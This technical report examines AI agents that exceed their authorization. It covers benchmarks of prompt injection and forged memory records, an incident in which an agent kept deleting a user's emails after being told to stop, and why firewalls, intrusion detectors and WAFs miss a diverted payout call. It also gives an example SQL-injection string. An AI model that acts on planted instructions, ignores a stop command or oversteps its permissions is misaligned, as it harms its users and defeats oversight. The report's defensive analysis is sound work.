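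The figure could be too low or too high as a guide to everyday use. It excludes any overreach that the researchers did not list for a task. The runs also lasted about five minutes at most, so they leave out problems that develop over days. But every task includes a pressure chosen because it might lead an agent to overreach, and many everyday tasks include none.

Another benchmark, *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), found much higher rates. It gives agents access that is useful for the task but unnecessary, and the most capable models exceeded their authorization at rates of 0.43 to 0.61. The benchmark excludes tasks on which agents trivially complied, which by itself raises the average. Most of the overreach was still avoidable, because the benchmark also excludes tasks that could not be done without it, and at least one run succeeded within bounds on 86.18 percent of the tasks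 analysed.

In that benchmark, overreach increased with capability, whereas AuthorizationBench found no correlation between completing tasks and exceeding authority. Neither result gives a merchant reason to expect a more capable model to follow its instructions more closely when no attacker is involved.

### An instruction lost in a long context

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the agent's software has to shorten it, usually by replacing older parts with a summary. If the summary keeps the goal but drops a restriction, the agent can appear to have permission for actions the user restricted. For example, a user may have written "wait for my approval", but if the summary omits this, the model receives only a request to tidy the inbox, a list of messages and a tool that deletes them.

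This appears to have happened to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog article, quotes her posts on X about the incident. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real email account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The same procedure had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but the real inbox was much larger. The agent began deleting messages and continued after Yue told it to stop. She wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

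The restriction plausibly disappeared when the software shortened the conversation, but the posts alone do not establish this. Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence either way, because her question restated the rule and the model could have apologized whether or not the rule was in its context when it deleted the messages. An investigator would need the exact text the model received before each deletion to settle the question.

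Either way, Yue had clearly told the agent to wait, but its credential did not reflect that instruction, and the email account still accepted deletions. Some AuthorizationBench tasks create a similar pressure, in which a large amount of ordinary material causes the agent to lose an early detail that set the limits of the task. The agent can still go back and reread that detail.

### Unclear and conflicting instructions

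Sometimes the instruction doesn't make clear what the agent is permitted to do. If the merchant's employee tells the support agent to "sort out the angry customers", the agent might write apologies, issue refunds or close accounts. If the model acts on its own interpretation without asking, the employee discovers any misunderstanding only after the call has been made.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* lists several ways instructions can be unclear. They include vague requests, phrases with two plausible meanings, incompatible goals that the user has not ranked, a standing setting that conflicts with the current request, and old instructions that still seem to apply. For instance, a merchant might have allowed generous refunds during a holiday sale, and the agent might find that permission in its memory in March.

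Reviewers can disagree about whether an agent exceeded its permission in a given run. In one task, a performer asked an AI agent to send the performance dates in her show records to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer considered the extra details outside the permission, while the language model that judged the runs treated them as context. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs that both assessed, so such disputes have little effect on the overall rate. But a runtime that must allow or deny this email has to choose one of the two readings.

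Asking the user is the obvious remedy, and agents went out of authorization in 14.0 percent of runs where they consulted the user before completing the task, compared with 21.6 percent of the rest. This does not establish that asking caused the improvement, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to notice. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked something and went out of authorization, the first question came too late, after the first unauthorized action. The simulated user also always answered, whereas a real user may be unavailable.

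Clear instructions are not enough to prevent unauthorized calls when several agents share a system. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, each agent is told explicitly which resources it is responsible for, but its broader permissions still let it act on another agent's task.

### How often models follow a planted instruction

Other tests measure how often a model proposes the call that an attacker wants. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test of 27 models against the more persuasive kind of injection, which is presented as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, suited to large volumes of routine work, attempted the unauthorized action in an average of 60.3 percent of trials. The average for the 15 flagship models was 18.9 percent.

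Both groups had high outliers, so price does not reliably predict a model's behaviour. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, both in the cheaper group, attempted the action in every trial. Among the flagships, GLM-5.2 did so in 8.7 percent of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none. The sweep has no confidence interval for the difference between the two averages. Mellafe Zuvic suggests that companies run their agents on the cheaper models, but this is an inference from cost, not a finding about what companies use. If it is right, a support agent that reads strangers' emails is likely to run on a model that follows instructions in those emails comparatively often.

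An attacker can also plant a false permission. Jun Wen Leong, an independent researcher, tested this in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (August 2026, revised October). His agents manage files, which they can delete, and keep notes in a memory. The attacker adds a record to that memory that claims special authority and orders a deletion. In this test, mentioned earlier, three OpenAI models attempted the forbidden call in nearly every trial and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none, with 316 to 450 trials per model.

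Leong's other tests suggest caution in ranking the models by these results. In one test, the agent's memory contained a colleague's casual request that gave a reason for the deletion but claimed no authority. All ten models he tested, including two Claude models, acted on it in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Nothing in that set-up prohibited deletion. The high rates with the forged record may therefore partly reflect a readiness to act on any plausible note, rather than a belief in false authority.

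Leong also withdrew an interpretation from the August version, in which a keyword count suggested that GPT-4.1-mini had nearly always recognised the forgery and deleted the files anyway. When he repeated the test and kept the full responses, he found that the count had mostly picked up denials, such as a statement that there was no sign of fabrication. Two language models judged 150 of these responses and never both concluded that GPT-4.1-mini had treated the claim as fabricated. At least in this test, the model failed because it found the record plausible.

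### What training changes

Developers train models to resist injection, which probably helps. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* describes two methods. *Instruction hierarchy* training teaches models to prioritize instructions from privileged sources, such as the system prompt, over text from elsewhere. SecAlign uses preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, to teach it to resist injected instructions better.

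Newer models often resist attacks much better than older ones. Leong ran four attack scenarios on 37 models, using multi-turn conversations he had prepared in advance. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models carried out the attacker's request in 80 to 100 percent of trials, but Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash did so in at most 2.5 percent. No attack succeeded in 14,613 responses from eight Anthropic models. In a separate test, an automated attacker used 900 queries to revise its text against Claude Sonnet 5 and never succeeded. A merchant who replaces a weak model with one of these removes a large share of attempted unauthorized calls.

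None of these comparisons isolates training as the cause. Two generations of a model differ in many respects, and the provider may also filter requests before they reach the model, as happened in 255 of the Anthropic responses. A model can also score zero because it rarely calls the tool at all. In one of Leong's set-ups, Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out none of 50 deletions that the user had authorized, so its score of zero under attack is not evidence that it resists attacks.

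An attack success rate of zero can also depend on how the attack is worded. GPT-5.5 never obeyed an attack full of conspicuous markers of authority, but it obeyed calmer versions in about 81 to 100 percent of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted open claims of authority but deleted the files in 69.3 percent of trials when the request was one item in a list of mundane tasks. Training a model to refuse suspicious language is still worthwhile because it makes the attacker work harder, but it offers less protection against an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence.

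Making models more resistant to attackers may also do little to reduce overreach. In the paired tasks of AuthorizationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorization in 11.7 percent of runs with a malicious injection and 18.4 percent of runs with an ordinary pressure. The other three models also exceeded their authorization more often under ordinary pressure. A focus on injected commands during training could explain this difference, but the study did not examine how developers trained the models.

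### What the percentages count

These results range from none of the runs to all of them, but they are not directly comparable because the tests gave agents different reasons to exceed their authority and measured different things.

| Test | What the agent faced | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthorizationBench | Ordinary pressures in 168 tasks, malicious instructions in 118 | A listed action that the agent carried out on mock services | 19.2% of runs |
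| *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* | Extra access that was useful but unnecessary | Going beyond the authorization | Rates of 0.43 to 0.61 for the most capable models |
| Mellafe Zuvic's 27-model sweep | An injection that looked like part of the task | An attempted call, or reproduction of a marker planted as evidence | Mean rates of 0.603 and 0.189 |
| Leong's spoofed record | A forged record in the agent's memory | An attempted deletion | 99.4% to 100% for three models, 0% for one |

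Even a single set of trials can yield very different rates, depending on which calls are counted. Leong tested 50 wordings of the forged permission on 29 models, with one directory protected. Before collecting the data, he had decided to count only deletions that named this directory, and the average rate was 1.21 percent. Many models instead tried to delete the folder that contained it, which on a real computer would normally remove the protected directory too. Including those calls raised the rate to 12.9 percent, and counting every deletion raised it to 20.2 percent. Leong chose to include deletions of the containing folder after seeing the data, which is a reason for some caution, but the resulting rate describes the likely damage better than the first.

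The operator's instructions also matter. When Leong used a system prompt that gave the agent read-only access and prohibited deletion, along with a new set of attack texts, the rate across 15 models was 1.76 percent. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, made 120 of the 132 attempts. Because he changed the system prompt and the attack texts together, it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the prohibition. The rate can also depend on which version of a model answers. Under the same conditions, one version of GPT-4.1 deleted files in 1 of 126 trials and another in 16 of 74.

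None of these percentages is a breach rate, meaning the share of real tasks in which an unauthorized action takes effect. Every trial in the injection tests contained an attack, whereas most emails to a shop are ordinary customer requests. An attempted call must also pass any checks the runtime applies. AuthorizationBench let agents carry out their calls, but only on mock services and in situations chosen to tempt them. These tests address how often a model proposes an unauthorized call when it is attacked or tempted. To estimate a breach rate, a merchant would also need to know how often its agent meets such situations and how often the runtime lets the call through.

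Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* presents 188 cases in which, according to the company, agents caused damage without any attackers. The collection is evidence that such failures happen outside laboratories, but it cannot provide a rate, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without incident, and such collections include only cases that somebody noticed and disclosed. Cyera also sells products for securing AI agents, so it benefits when the problem looks large. In addition, damage alone does not establish that a call was unauthorized.

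### A small rate over many calls

Suppose the merchant chooses a resistant model, writes a strict system prompt, and reduces unauthorized calls to one ticket in 1,000. Its agent handles 200 tickets a day. If tickets are independent, the chance of at least one unauthorized call in *n* tickets is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of such a call on a single ticket.

If *p* is 0.001, the chance of at least one unauthorized call is about 18 percent in one day, 63 percent over five days, and more than 99 percent over 30 days. The merchant should expect about six unauthorized calls among the 6,000 tickets in those 30 days. If *p* were ten times lower, the chance over 30 days would still be about 45 percent.

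A model that never fails in a test may still fail in use. In one of Leong's experiments, two models resisted increasingly strong claims of authority in all 300 trials. By the usual statistical rule, zero failures in 300 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 percent. At that rate, an attacker who sent 200 emails making such claims would have an 87 percent chance of at least one success.

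Real failures are not independent, however. AuthorizationBench ran 30 tasks three times in each of 24 configurations, for 720 combinations of task and configuration. In 24.3 percent of the combinations, the agent exceeded its authorization at least once. If each run had an independent 19.2 percent chance of this, the figure would have been about 47 percent. Some combinations evidently fail repeatedly while others do not. The merchant may therefore go longer without an incident than the formula suggests, then find that the agent has mishandled every ticket of a certain kind.

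This pattern favours an attacker, who can try different wordings and reuse one that works. Leong's automated attacker needed 62 queries to find a promising text against GPT-4.1-mini, which had a defence in its prompt, and that text then succeeded on all 120 further tasks. The text no longer worked on the model in later tests, but a real attacker could have used it in the meantime. A shop might tolerate six mistaken ten-dollar refunds a month, but one diverted payout account can cost it all its takings until somebody notices. It therefore needs a check that refuses unauthorized changes to the payout account, however rarely the model proposes them.

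## What a network firewall can see of a tool call

The network firewall that many companies already run allows or blocks connections between machines. It may not stop a diverted payout, because some tool calls need no connection and others travel inside a connection that the merchant has deliberately allowed.

### How a firewall decides

Computers exchange data over a network in *packets*, small units that each begin with a header. The most basic firewalls compare this header with a list of rules, according to *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Five fields define a connection: the source address, the source port, the destination address, the destination port and the transport protocol, such as TCP. An address identifies a machine, and the destination port usually identifies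 a service on it, such as port 443 for HTTPS.

Most firewalls also keep a table of open connections. When the agent's machine contacts the payment company, the firewall checks its rules and, if one permits the connection, adds an entry to the table. According to the NIST guide, the firewall marks the entry as "established" once the two machines complete TCP's opening exchange. It then lets through all later traffic that matches the entry.

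A rule on addresses and ports applies to a connection, not to each message sent over it. AWS's *Limitations and caveats for stateful rules in Amazon Network Firewall* explains that the firewall's engine evaluates such a rule only for the first packet in each direction. An agent runtime can keep one connection open and send many requests over it, so a single decision may cover hours of tool calls.

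*Next-generation firewalls* examine more than the header. They can identify an application from its traffic, whatever port it uses. They can search for *intrusion signatures*, patterns taken from known attacks, and many can decrypt TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. Some can also block a single function of a service. In the NIST guide's example, a firewall can block the command that writes files to a server over FTP, an older file transfer protocol. This is close to capability gating, but it happens on the network instead of in the runtime.

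Vendors have started to apply application identification to agents. The firewall maker Check Point announced in *New MCP Signature Now Available in Application Control* that its products could detect and block MCP traffic, and that it was still working on restrictions for individual tools. Cloudflare followed on 14 August 2026 with a beta feature that lets administrators write rules for MCP traffic passing through its web gateway (Hayes, 2026, *Cloudflare Gateway MCP Detection Makes Shadow MCP Visible*). These features help a company find agents that connect to unapproved servers, but they do not help with the merchant's payout agent, whose MCP traffic is expected.

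### A rule for an approved service

Suppose the merchant's agent runs on machines with addresses from 10.20.0.0 to 10.20.0.255, and the payment company's API is at `api.payments.example`. The following rule adapts a pattern from AWS's *Examples of stateful rules for Network Firewall*. It uses the rule language of Suricata, an open-source program that inspects network traffic.

```
pass tls 10.20.0.0/24 any -> $EXTERNAL_NET 443 (ssl_state:client_hello;
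  tls.sni; content:"api.payments.example"; startswith; endswith; nocase;
  sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

The word `pass` makes the firewall let matching traffic through, and `tls` specifies the protocol. The source is any port on the agent's machines. The destination is port 443 on any address outside the merchant's network, which the variable `$EXTERNAL_NET` represents. The conditions in brackets apply to the *client hello*, the first message of a TLS connection, which contains the name of the server the runtime is connecting to. The whole name must match `api.payments.example`, ignoring case. The last two items are the rule's ID and revision numbers.

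The merchant also needs a default that drops all other traffic. AWS's *How do I configure my Network Firewall rules* describes this as a domain allowlist, where the firewall sends traffic only to listed domains.

The payout call with the merchant's account and the one with the attacker's both go from the same machine to the same server on the same port, so the firewall passes both. The encrypted messages can also have the same length, because `acct_MERCHANT_001` and `acct_ATTACKER_999` each contain 17 characters. The merchant could restrict the rule to one machine or to particular addresses at the payment company, but this would affect both calls equally. The runtime also sends the client hello before any request, so the firewall has approved the connection before the account number leaves the machine.

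The server name in the client hello may become harder to read. It is one of the few sensitive details that TLS 1.3, the current version, leaves unencrypted. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, an internet standard by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues from March 2026, specifies how a client can encrypt it. An observer can then tell which hosting provider the client is contacting, but not which of the provider's servers. If a company's runtimes and tools adopt the standard, its firewall will need to decrypt the traffic or rely on addresses to distinguish an approved service from another at the same provider.

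### What reaches the firewall on each route

For each route a call can take, the table lists what a firewall on the network can and cannot observe.

| Route of the call | What the firewall can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Function in the runtime's own process | Nothing | The whole call |
| Program or shell command on the same computer | Nothing | The whole call, including any deletion of local files |
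| Internal database | An allowed connection, if the firewall lies between the two machines | Usually the query, and so whether it reads one row or erases a table |
| Remote service over HTTPS | Addresses, ports, timing, the amount of data and usually the server's name | The tool's name and its arguments |
| Remote service over HTTPS, with TLS decrypted | The request, including the tool's name and its arguments | Who permitted the action, and for which task |

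On the first two routes, the call itself produces no network traffic. If a local payout tool then contacts the payment company, the firewall can see that connection, but it will look like any other from the same machine to that company.

Whether a tool call to a database passes through a firewall depends on where the firewall is. Many firewalls are at the edge of a company's network, and traffic between two internal machines may never reach them. When it does, the firewall normally applies a rule that lets the runtime's machine reach the database's port. Firewalls that parse SQL, the usual query language for databases, have existed since at least 2009 and could block commands that erase tables, as long as they can read the traffic. They would also block those commands during legitimate maintenance, unless the administrator makes exceptions for certain machines or accounts.

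Many organisations run several virtual machines on one physical computer. According to the NIST guide, an external firewall cannot monitor traffic that passes directly between them. If the merchant runs the agent and the database in separate virtual machines on the same computer, their traffic can bypass the company's firewall even though the two have separate network addresses. Some virtualization software includes its own firewall, which can monitor this traffic.

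### What decryption adds

To read HTTPS traffic, a firewall has to act as a proxy. It accepts the runtime's connection in place of the payment company, decrypts and examines the request, then forwards it to the company over a second encrypted connection. This works only if the agent's machine trusts the firewall's certificate, which the merchant can arrange on machines it manages.

If the payout service is an MCP server, the decrypted request looks roughly like this:

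```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: update_payout_account

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "update_payout_account",
            "arguments": {"account": "acct_ATTACKER_999"}}}
```

The Model Context Protocol has required the two headers that begin with `Mcp-` since July 2026, so that gateways can route and limit requests without parsing the body. TLS encrypts these headers along with the rest of the request, so they help only a device that decrypts the traffic or receives it already decrypted.

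With the tool's name in a header, a gateway can easily apply capability gating, but the merchant needs `update_payout_account` to work.

A server's developers can also choose arguments for the client to copy into headers. If the client copied `account`, even a simple gateway could read the account number. But the Model Context Protocol document that introduced these headers prohibits gateways and servers from trusting the values when making security decisions, because a language model or a malicious client may have influenced them. A header that implies access to a particular resource must be checked separately against the user's permissions.

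According to the trade news site PPC Land, a web gateway that decrypts traffic can also associate each request with a user and a device, and some gateways can scan the arguments for confidential data. When an employee makes requests in a browser, the user's identity is much of the information needed to decide whether to allow them. But the agent's two payout calls both come from the same user and device.

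### MCP traffic and intrusion detectors

Unlike allowlists, signatures and statistical detectors flag traffic that resembles an attack, so they might in principle find an unauthorized call inside an allowed connection. Agents send requests at machine speed, which is one reason to expect alarms. Malware often contacts its controller for instructions at regular intervals, which security engineers call *beaconing*.

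*When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, September 2026) reports a test at the University of Calgary of how two widely used tools respond to MCP traffic. Sohail built a small network of containers on one computer and wrote a program that generated eleven patterns of traffic. One pattern imitated a person browsing the web, one imitated routine automation, and two imitated malware contacting its controller. The other seven were variants of MCP traffic. One of these imitated a single agent that pauses to reason between calls, and another imitated a group of agents that send requests continuously.

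Sohail ran each pattern with TLS, with a proxy decrypting the traffic, and with no encryption. Each of the 33 combinations ran five times, for 60 seconds each time. The first tool, Suricata, used 44,236 active rules from Emerging Threats Open, a free public collection. The second, RITA, scores how regularly one machine contacts another on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0. Sohail treated 0.8 as the threshold for action.

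When TLS encrypted the traffic, the sensors could record addresses, ports, timing and data volumes. They also fingerprinted the client software from the way it opened its TLS connection. The fingerprint suggested a program rather than a browser and matched no known malware. When the proxy decrypted the traffic, the sensors could read MCP method names and arguments, including terminal commands, SQL queries and file paths.

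Suricata raised no alerts about MCP traffic in either case. Without encryption, two MCP patterns produced an average of 0.25 alerts per run, which Sohail traced to a header missing from the test program's requests. This average probably leaves out a run, since five runs cannot average 0.25 alerts. RITA scored all eleven patterns 0.0 in all three conditions.

The Suricata result is easy to believe because the rules describe known malware and exploits, and a well-formed request to run an SQL query is neither. Even with the command in plain text, Suricata had no rule that would flag it.

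The RITA result is much weaker, because the simulated malware also scored 0.0. Sohail explains that each malware run produced fewer than 12 connection records, below the minimum RITA needs. But Sohail interprets the same score for the MCP patterns as a real gap in detection, arguing that an agent's pauses are too irregular to resemble beaconing. That explanation does not fit the group of agents, whose requests came at regular intervals. The MCP runs may also have fallen below RITA's minimum. The faster malware pattern sent about 600 requests in a run but produced fewer than 12 connection records, so the test program must have sent many requests over each connection, and it may have done the same for the MCP patterns.

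The traffic was synthetic, the simulated MCP server returned responses of random length, and the test did not compare permitted calls with unauthorized ones. Both tools are also intrusion detectors, whereas a firewall with a strict allowlist could have blocked or allowed every connection, depending on what its administrator had approved. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that one large set of standard signatures does not flag ordinary MCP requests, even when the detector can read them.

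Sohail proposes writing detection rules that parse MCP messages and check for suspicious arguments. Sohail also proposes labelling agent traffic in the opening message of a TLS connection, in the field that lists the protocols a client can use, so that a firewall can identify the traffic without decrypting it. Encrypted Client Hello can hide that field as well as the server name, so a company would have to choose between the label and the privacy that Encrypted Client Hello provides.

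### Malicious code inside a tool

Network traffic can clearly reveal some attacks on agents. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tested a detector for tools whose code somebody has altered. Such a tool keeps its name, description, inputs and outputs, so neither the model nor the user notices the change, but it does something extra whenever it runs.

In one case, a user asks for the current time in Kolkata. The agent calls the right tool and receives the correct time. Meanwhile, the altered code sends dozens of requests to a device on the internal network to copy its configuration. A log of the tool call looks normal, but the network traffic is suspicious because a program that looks up the time has no reason to contact that device.

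Yuan and colleagues collected 984 tools from 109 real MCP servers and inserted code for 29 attack techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. For each tool call, ShieldNet records the packets and uses a local proxy to decrypt the web traffic. It converts both into a chronological list of events. A small language model, trained on about 6,000 such examples, classifies the list as benign or as one of the attack techniques.

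The usual measure for such detectors is F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that raise an alarm. On individual traffic recordings, ShieldNet reached an F1 of 0.995 and raised false alarms on 0.8 percent of benign recordings. The next table gives results for whole tools, where one suspicious recording is enough to flag a tool.

| Detector | Benign tools flagged | F1 |
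|---|---|---|
| ShieldNet | 2.2% | 0.998 |
| ShieldNet without decryption | 89.6% | 0.977 |
| Suricata | 0.0% | 0.062 |
| Safe-NID, a detector based on machine learning | 100% | 0.974 |

Without decryption, ShieldNet misclassified most of the agents' normal encrypted traffic as data theft. Suricata again raised almost no alarms, this time with real attack code present.

Safe-NID flagged every benign tool and still achieved an F1 of 0.974 because almost everything in the test was an attack. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of attacks, so a value of 0.974 implies that about 95 percent of the samples were malicious. F1 is therefore nearly useless for comparing detectors on this test, and the false alarm rate is the better measure.

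A second reason for caution is that the model may have learned partly to recognise a signal the researchers added. To confirm that an attack had run, they had each altered tool send a small signal, such as a ping, and kept only the attacks whose traffic contained it. They do not describe removing this signal before training, and a real attacker would not include it. If the model did learn to recognise it, that could also help explain why ShieldNet performed so well on three techniques absent from its training data.

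Even if ShieldNet works as well as reported, it depends on attacks producing extra traffic. Yuan and colleagues kept only techniques that leave a recognisable pattern on the network, and they state that ShieldNet does not capture purely local actions such as deleting a file or changing permissions. The diverted payout adds no traffic of the kind ShieldNet looks for, because the payment tool sends one request to the payment company, as it does for a legitimate change, and only the account number differs. A model that receives only the recording, without the list of verified accounts or the employee's message, would reasonably label both calls "benign".

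Some unauthorized calls to approved services stand out by their volume. If an agent that normally reads one record at a time exports a whole customer database, the amount of data rises sharply, and even a firewall that cannot decrypt the traffic may record the increase. A sudden burst of thousands of requests would also be noticeable. But a payout change, an email to the wrong person or a command to delete a table can each fit into a single short message.

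### One bad call in 10,000

About 19 of every 20 samples in ShieldNet's test were attacks, whereas nearly all tool calls in a working company are legitimate. An alarm is therefore much more likely to be false in a company than in the test.

Suppose that one of the merchant's calls in 10,000 is unauthorized. Suppose also that the merchant has a detector that never misses an unauthorized call and raises false alarms on only 0.8 percent of legitimate ones, the rate that ShieldNet achieved on recordings. Among 10,000 calls, it raises one correct alarm and about 80 false ones (0.008 × 9,999). The share of alarms that are correct is

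*b* / (*b* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.008 × 0.9999) ≈ 1.2 percent,

where *b* is the share of calls that are unauthorized and *f* is the false alarm rate. With the proportion of attacks in ShieldNet's test, the same detector would be right in more than 99.9 percent of its alarms.

At 200 tickets a day and five calls per ticket, 10,000 calls take ten days. Employees would investigate about eight false alarms a day and find one real problem in the ten days. If the firewall blocked the calls instead of raising alarms, about eight legitimate actions would fail each day. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be 80 times lower, or about one in 10,000.

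The example assumes that the detector can catch a diverted payout, though nothing in ShieldNet's results suggests that it would. Sohail cites the same statistical problem, the base-rate fallacy, as a reason even small error rates can make an intrusion detector useless in practice.

The merchant can improve these odds by checking only dangerous calls. If 20 of the 10,000 calls change a payout account and one of those is unauthorized, the detector would raise a false alarm on the other 19 about 15 percent of the time. But with only 20 such calls in ten days, an employee could review them all without the detector. The merchant would first have to decrypt the traffic and read the tool's name to select these calls on the network.

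### Limits on where an agent can connect

A rule about destinations avoids this problem because it blocks every connection the administrator has not approved, without estimating whether the traffic is malicious. A false alarm means only that somebody forgot to add a service to the approved list. The NIST guide recommends that organisations generally block all inbound and outbound traffic that their policy does not expressly permit.

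The merchant's support agent might need to connect only to the model provider, the mail service, the ticket system and the payment company. If the firewall's allowlist contains only these four, a malicious tool cannot send customer data directly to a server that its author controls. An agent that finds a key for another company's system cannot use it, because the firewall blocks the connection. The agent also cannot use a remote MCP server that an employee has added without approval.

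Scarfone and Hoffman also recommend firewalls inside a company, around sensitive functions such as accounting and personnel. The merchant can put the agent in its own network segment and let it reach only the ticket database. If an email then causes the model to query the payroll database, the firewall blocks the connection, even if the runtime has a valid password.

Such a rule could also have stopped the altered time tool, but only if the firewall was in the path between the tool and the device it contacted. In the traffic that Yuan and colleagues published, the two have neighbouring addresses and may share a network segment. A firewall at the edge of the company's network would not have been in that path. *Host-based firewalls*, which filter the traffic of the individual machines they run on, can block such connections. They can also control outbound traffic, which may keep malware on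 one machine from spreading to others, according to the NIST guide.

An allowlist protects most when it is short. A research agent needs access to much of the internet to read whatever pages a search returns, so an allowlist would prevent it from working. An approved service can also send data elsewhere. If a planted instruction makes the model email a quarterly report to an outsider, the runtime sends the message through the merchant's own mail service, which is on the list. The firewall limits the agent to four services, but the agent can still do anything at those services that its credentials allow.

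Firewall logs can help after an incident. AWS's rule examples include a keyword, `alert`, that logs connections the firewall has allowed. The merchant can use this log to see when the agent's machine contacted the payment company and whether another machine did too. If the log shows no other machine on the merchant's network connecting around the time of the change, an investigator has some reason to look at the agent first. The investigator still needs the runtime's own records to find out which account the agent sent and why.

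## What a web application firewall can see of a tool call

A web application firewall (WAF) is better placed than a network firewall to stop a diverted payout. It works on decrypted web requests, so it can read the tool's name and the account number without the setup a network firewall needs to decrypt traffic. But its standard rules search for text that resembles an attack, and the attacker's account number looks like any other account number.

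### Where a WAF is installed

A WAF usually works as a *reverse proxy*. It accepts requests on behalf of a web service, decrypts and examines them, and forwards those that its rules allow. The service's owner installs it to protect the service from whoever sends the requests.

The merchant may well have a WAF in front of its online shop to examine what visitors type into the search box and checkout form. The support agent's payout call goes out from the runtime to the payment company, so it never passes through this WAF. Neither does the outsider's email, which arrives through the mail service.

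The payment company probably has its own WAF, which receives the call. That WAF protects the payment company's software, usually with the same rules for every merchant. A merchant that runs its own MCP server over HTTP can also put a WAF in front of that server. A WAF does not examine calls that stay on one computer, because they involve no web request, or calls to most databases, because they use protocols other than HTTP.

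### From a request to a score

An HTTP request has a method such as POST, a path, headers and often a body. The WAF separates these parts and splits a JSON body into named values, so a rule can test a single value, such as `account`, on its own. Rules then compare the parts with known attack patterns.

Many WAFs use the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of such rules. More than 50 of them concern *SQL injection*. A service is vulnerable to this attack if it pastes a value from the request into a database query, because an attacker can then send a fragment of SQL instead of the expected value and change what the query does. *ModSecurity WAF and OWASP CRS project Testing plan and fine tuning*, a blog guide, quotes one of the rules, shortened here:

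```
SecRule ARGS "@rx (?i)union.*?select.*?from" \
    "id:942270,phase:2,t:urlDecodeUni"
```

`ARGS` stands for the values in the request. The pattern matches any value that contains the words "union", "select" and "from" in that order, in upper or lower case, with anything between them. In SQL, these words append the results of one query to those of another, and attackers use this to read tables they should not reach. `phase:2` makes the rule run once the request body is available, and the last item decodes characters the sender has disguised with web encoding.

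OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains that each matching rule adds points to a request's score according to the rule's severity: 5 for critical, 4 for error, 3 for warning and 2 for notice. The WAF runs the header rules, then the body rules, and refuses the request if the total reaches a threshold, 5 by default. At that threshold, one critical match is enough to block a request, as is a warning plus a notice.

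The WAF then scores the service's response in the same way, with a threshold of 4. By then the service has handled the request, so the WAF can only withhold the response. That can prevent a leak of customer data, but not a change to a payout account. The agent would receive an error instead of a confirmation and might try the change again.

Administrators can choose how strict the Core Rule Set is by selecting one of four *paranoia levels*, each of which adds rules to the one before. Level 1, the default, is meant to cause few false alarms. At level 4, according to OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels*, the rules detect almost every possible attack but also flag a lot of legitimate traffic.

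What a WAF blocks also depends on its threshold. Cloudflare offers thresholds of 25, 40 (the default) and 60 for its version of the rules. OWASP CRS objects that such high values are "not a proper implementation" and let attacks through. It estimates that a real SQL injection can easily score 15 or 20, which is high enough to be blocked at CRS's default threshold of 5 but not at any of Cloudflare's three. Cloudflare would then stop the attack only if another of its protections caught it. OWASP CRS also describes a common practice of starting a new installation with a threshold as high as 10,000 and lowering it gradually, so a WAF newly placed in front of an MCP server may block almost nothing at first.

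### Three payout requests

Suppose the payment company's WAF uses the Core Rule Set with its default settings. It receives the authorized payout change from the earlier example, the diverted one, and a request that carries an SQL injection in place of an account number. All three call `update_payout_account` and have the same valid token. Working through the scoring by hand gives these results:

| Request | Value of `account` | Score | Decision |
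|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized change | `acct_MERCHANT_001` | 0 | Pass |
| Diverted payout | `acct_ATTACKER_999` | 0 | Pass |
| SQL injection | `x' UNION SELECT api_key FROM merchants --` | 5 or more | Refuse |

The quotation mark in the injection is meant to end the text value in the payment company's query, so that the database executes the rest as SQL. The injected value matches the rule quoted above. At the default score of 5 points for most detected attacks, this match alone reaches the threshold, and other injection rules are likely to add more points.

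The two account numbers consist of letters, digits and underscores, and neither resembles an attack. If the runtime's HTTP software omits an expected header, both payout calls may gain a few points. Their scores would still be equal, so lowering the threshold would not separate them. A higher paranoia level would help only if one of its rules happened to match the word "ATTACKER", and a real attacker's account would have an inconspicuous number.

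The injection in this example may well be the least dangerous of the unauthorized requests. If the payment company's programmers keep values separate from the text of their queries, as is standard practice, the database looks for an account with that odd name and finds none. The WAF can't detect that the query is handled safely, so it blocks the request anyway. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* gives a similar example, in which a rule flags harmless HTML in a blog post because the WAF can't detect that WordPress, the program behind it, already controls which HTML an author may use. The diverted payout needs no defect in the payment company's software, so it succeeds if the WAF lets it through.

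### When the argument is supposed to be SQL

The injection rules are useful because a bank account number should never contain SQL. Some tools exist to run SQL, however, like the `execute_sql` tool in the MCP specification's example. An employee who is preparing a newsletter might ask an agent for the addresses of all customers and subscribers, and the agent might send this query:

```sql
SELECT email FROM customers UNION SELECT email FROM subscribers
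```

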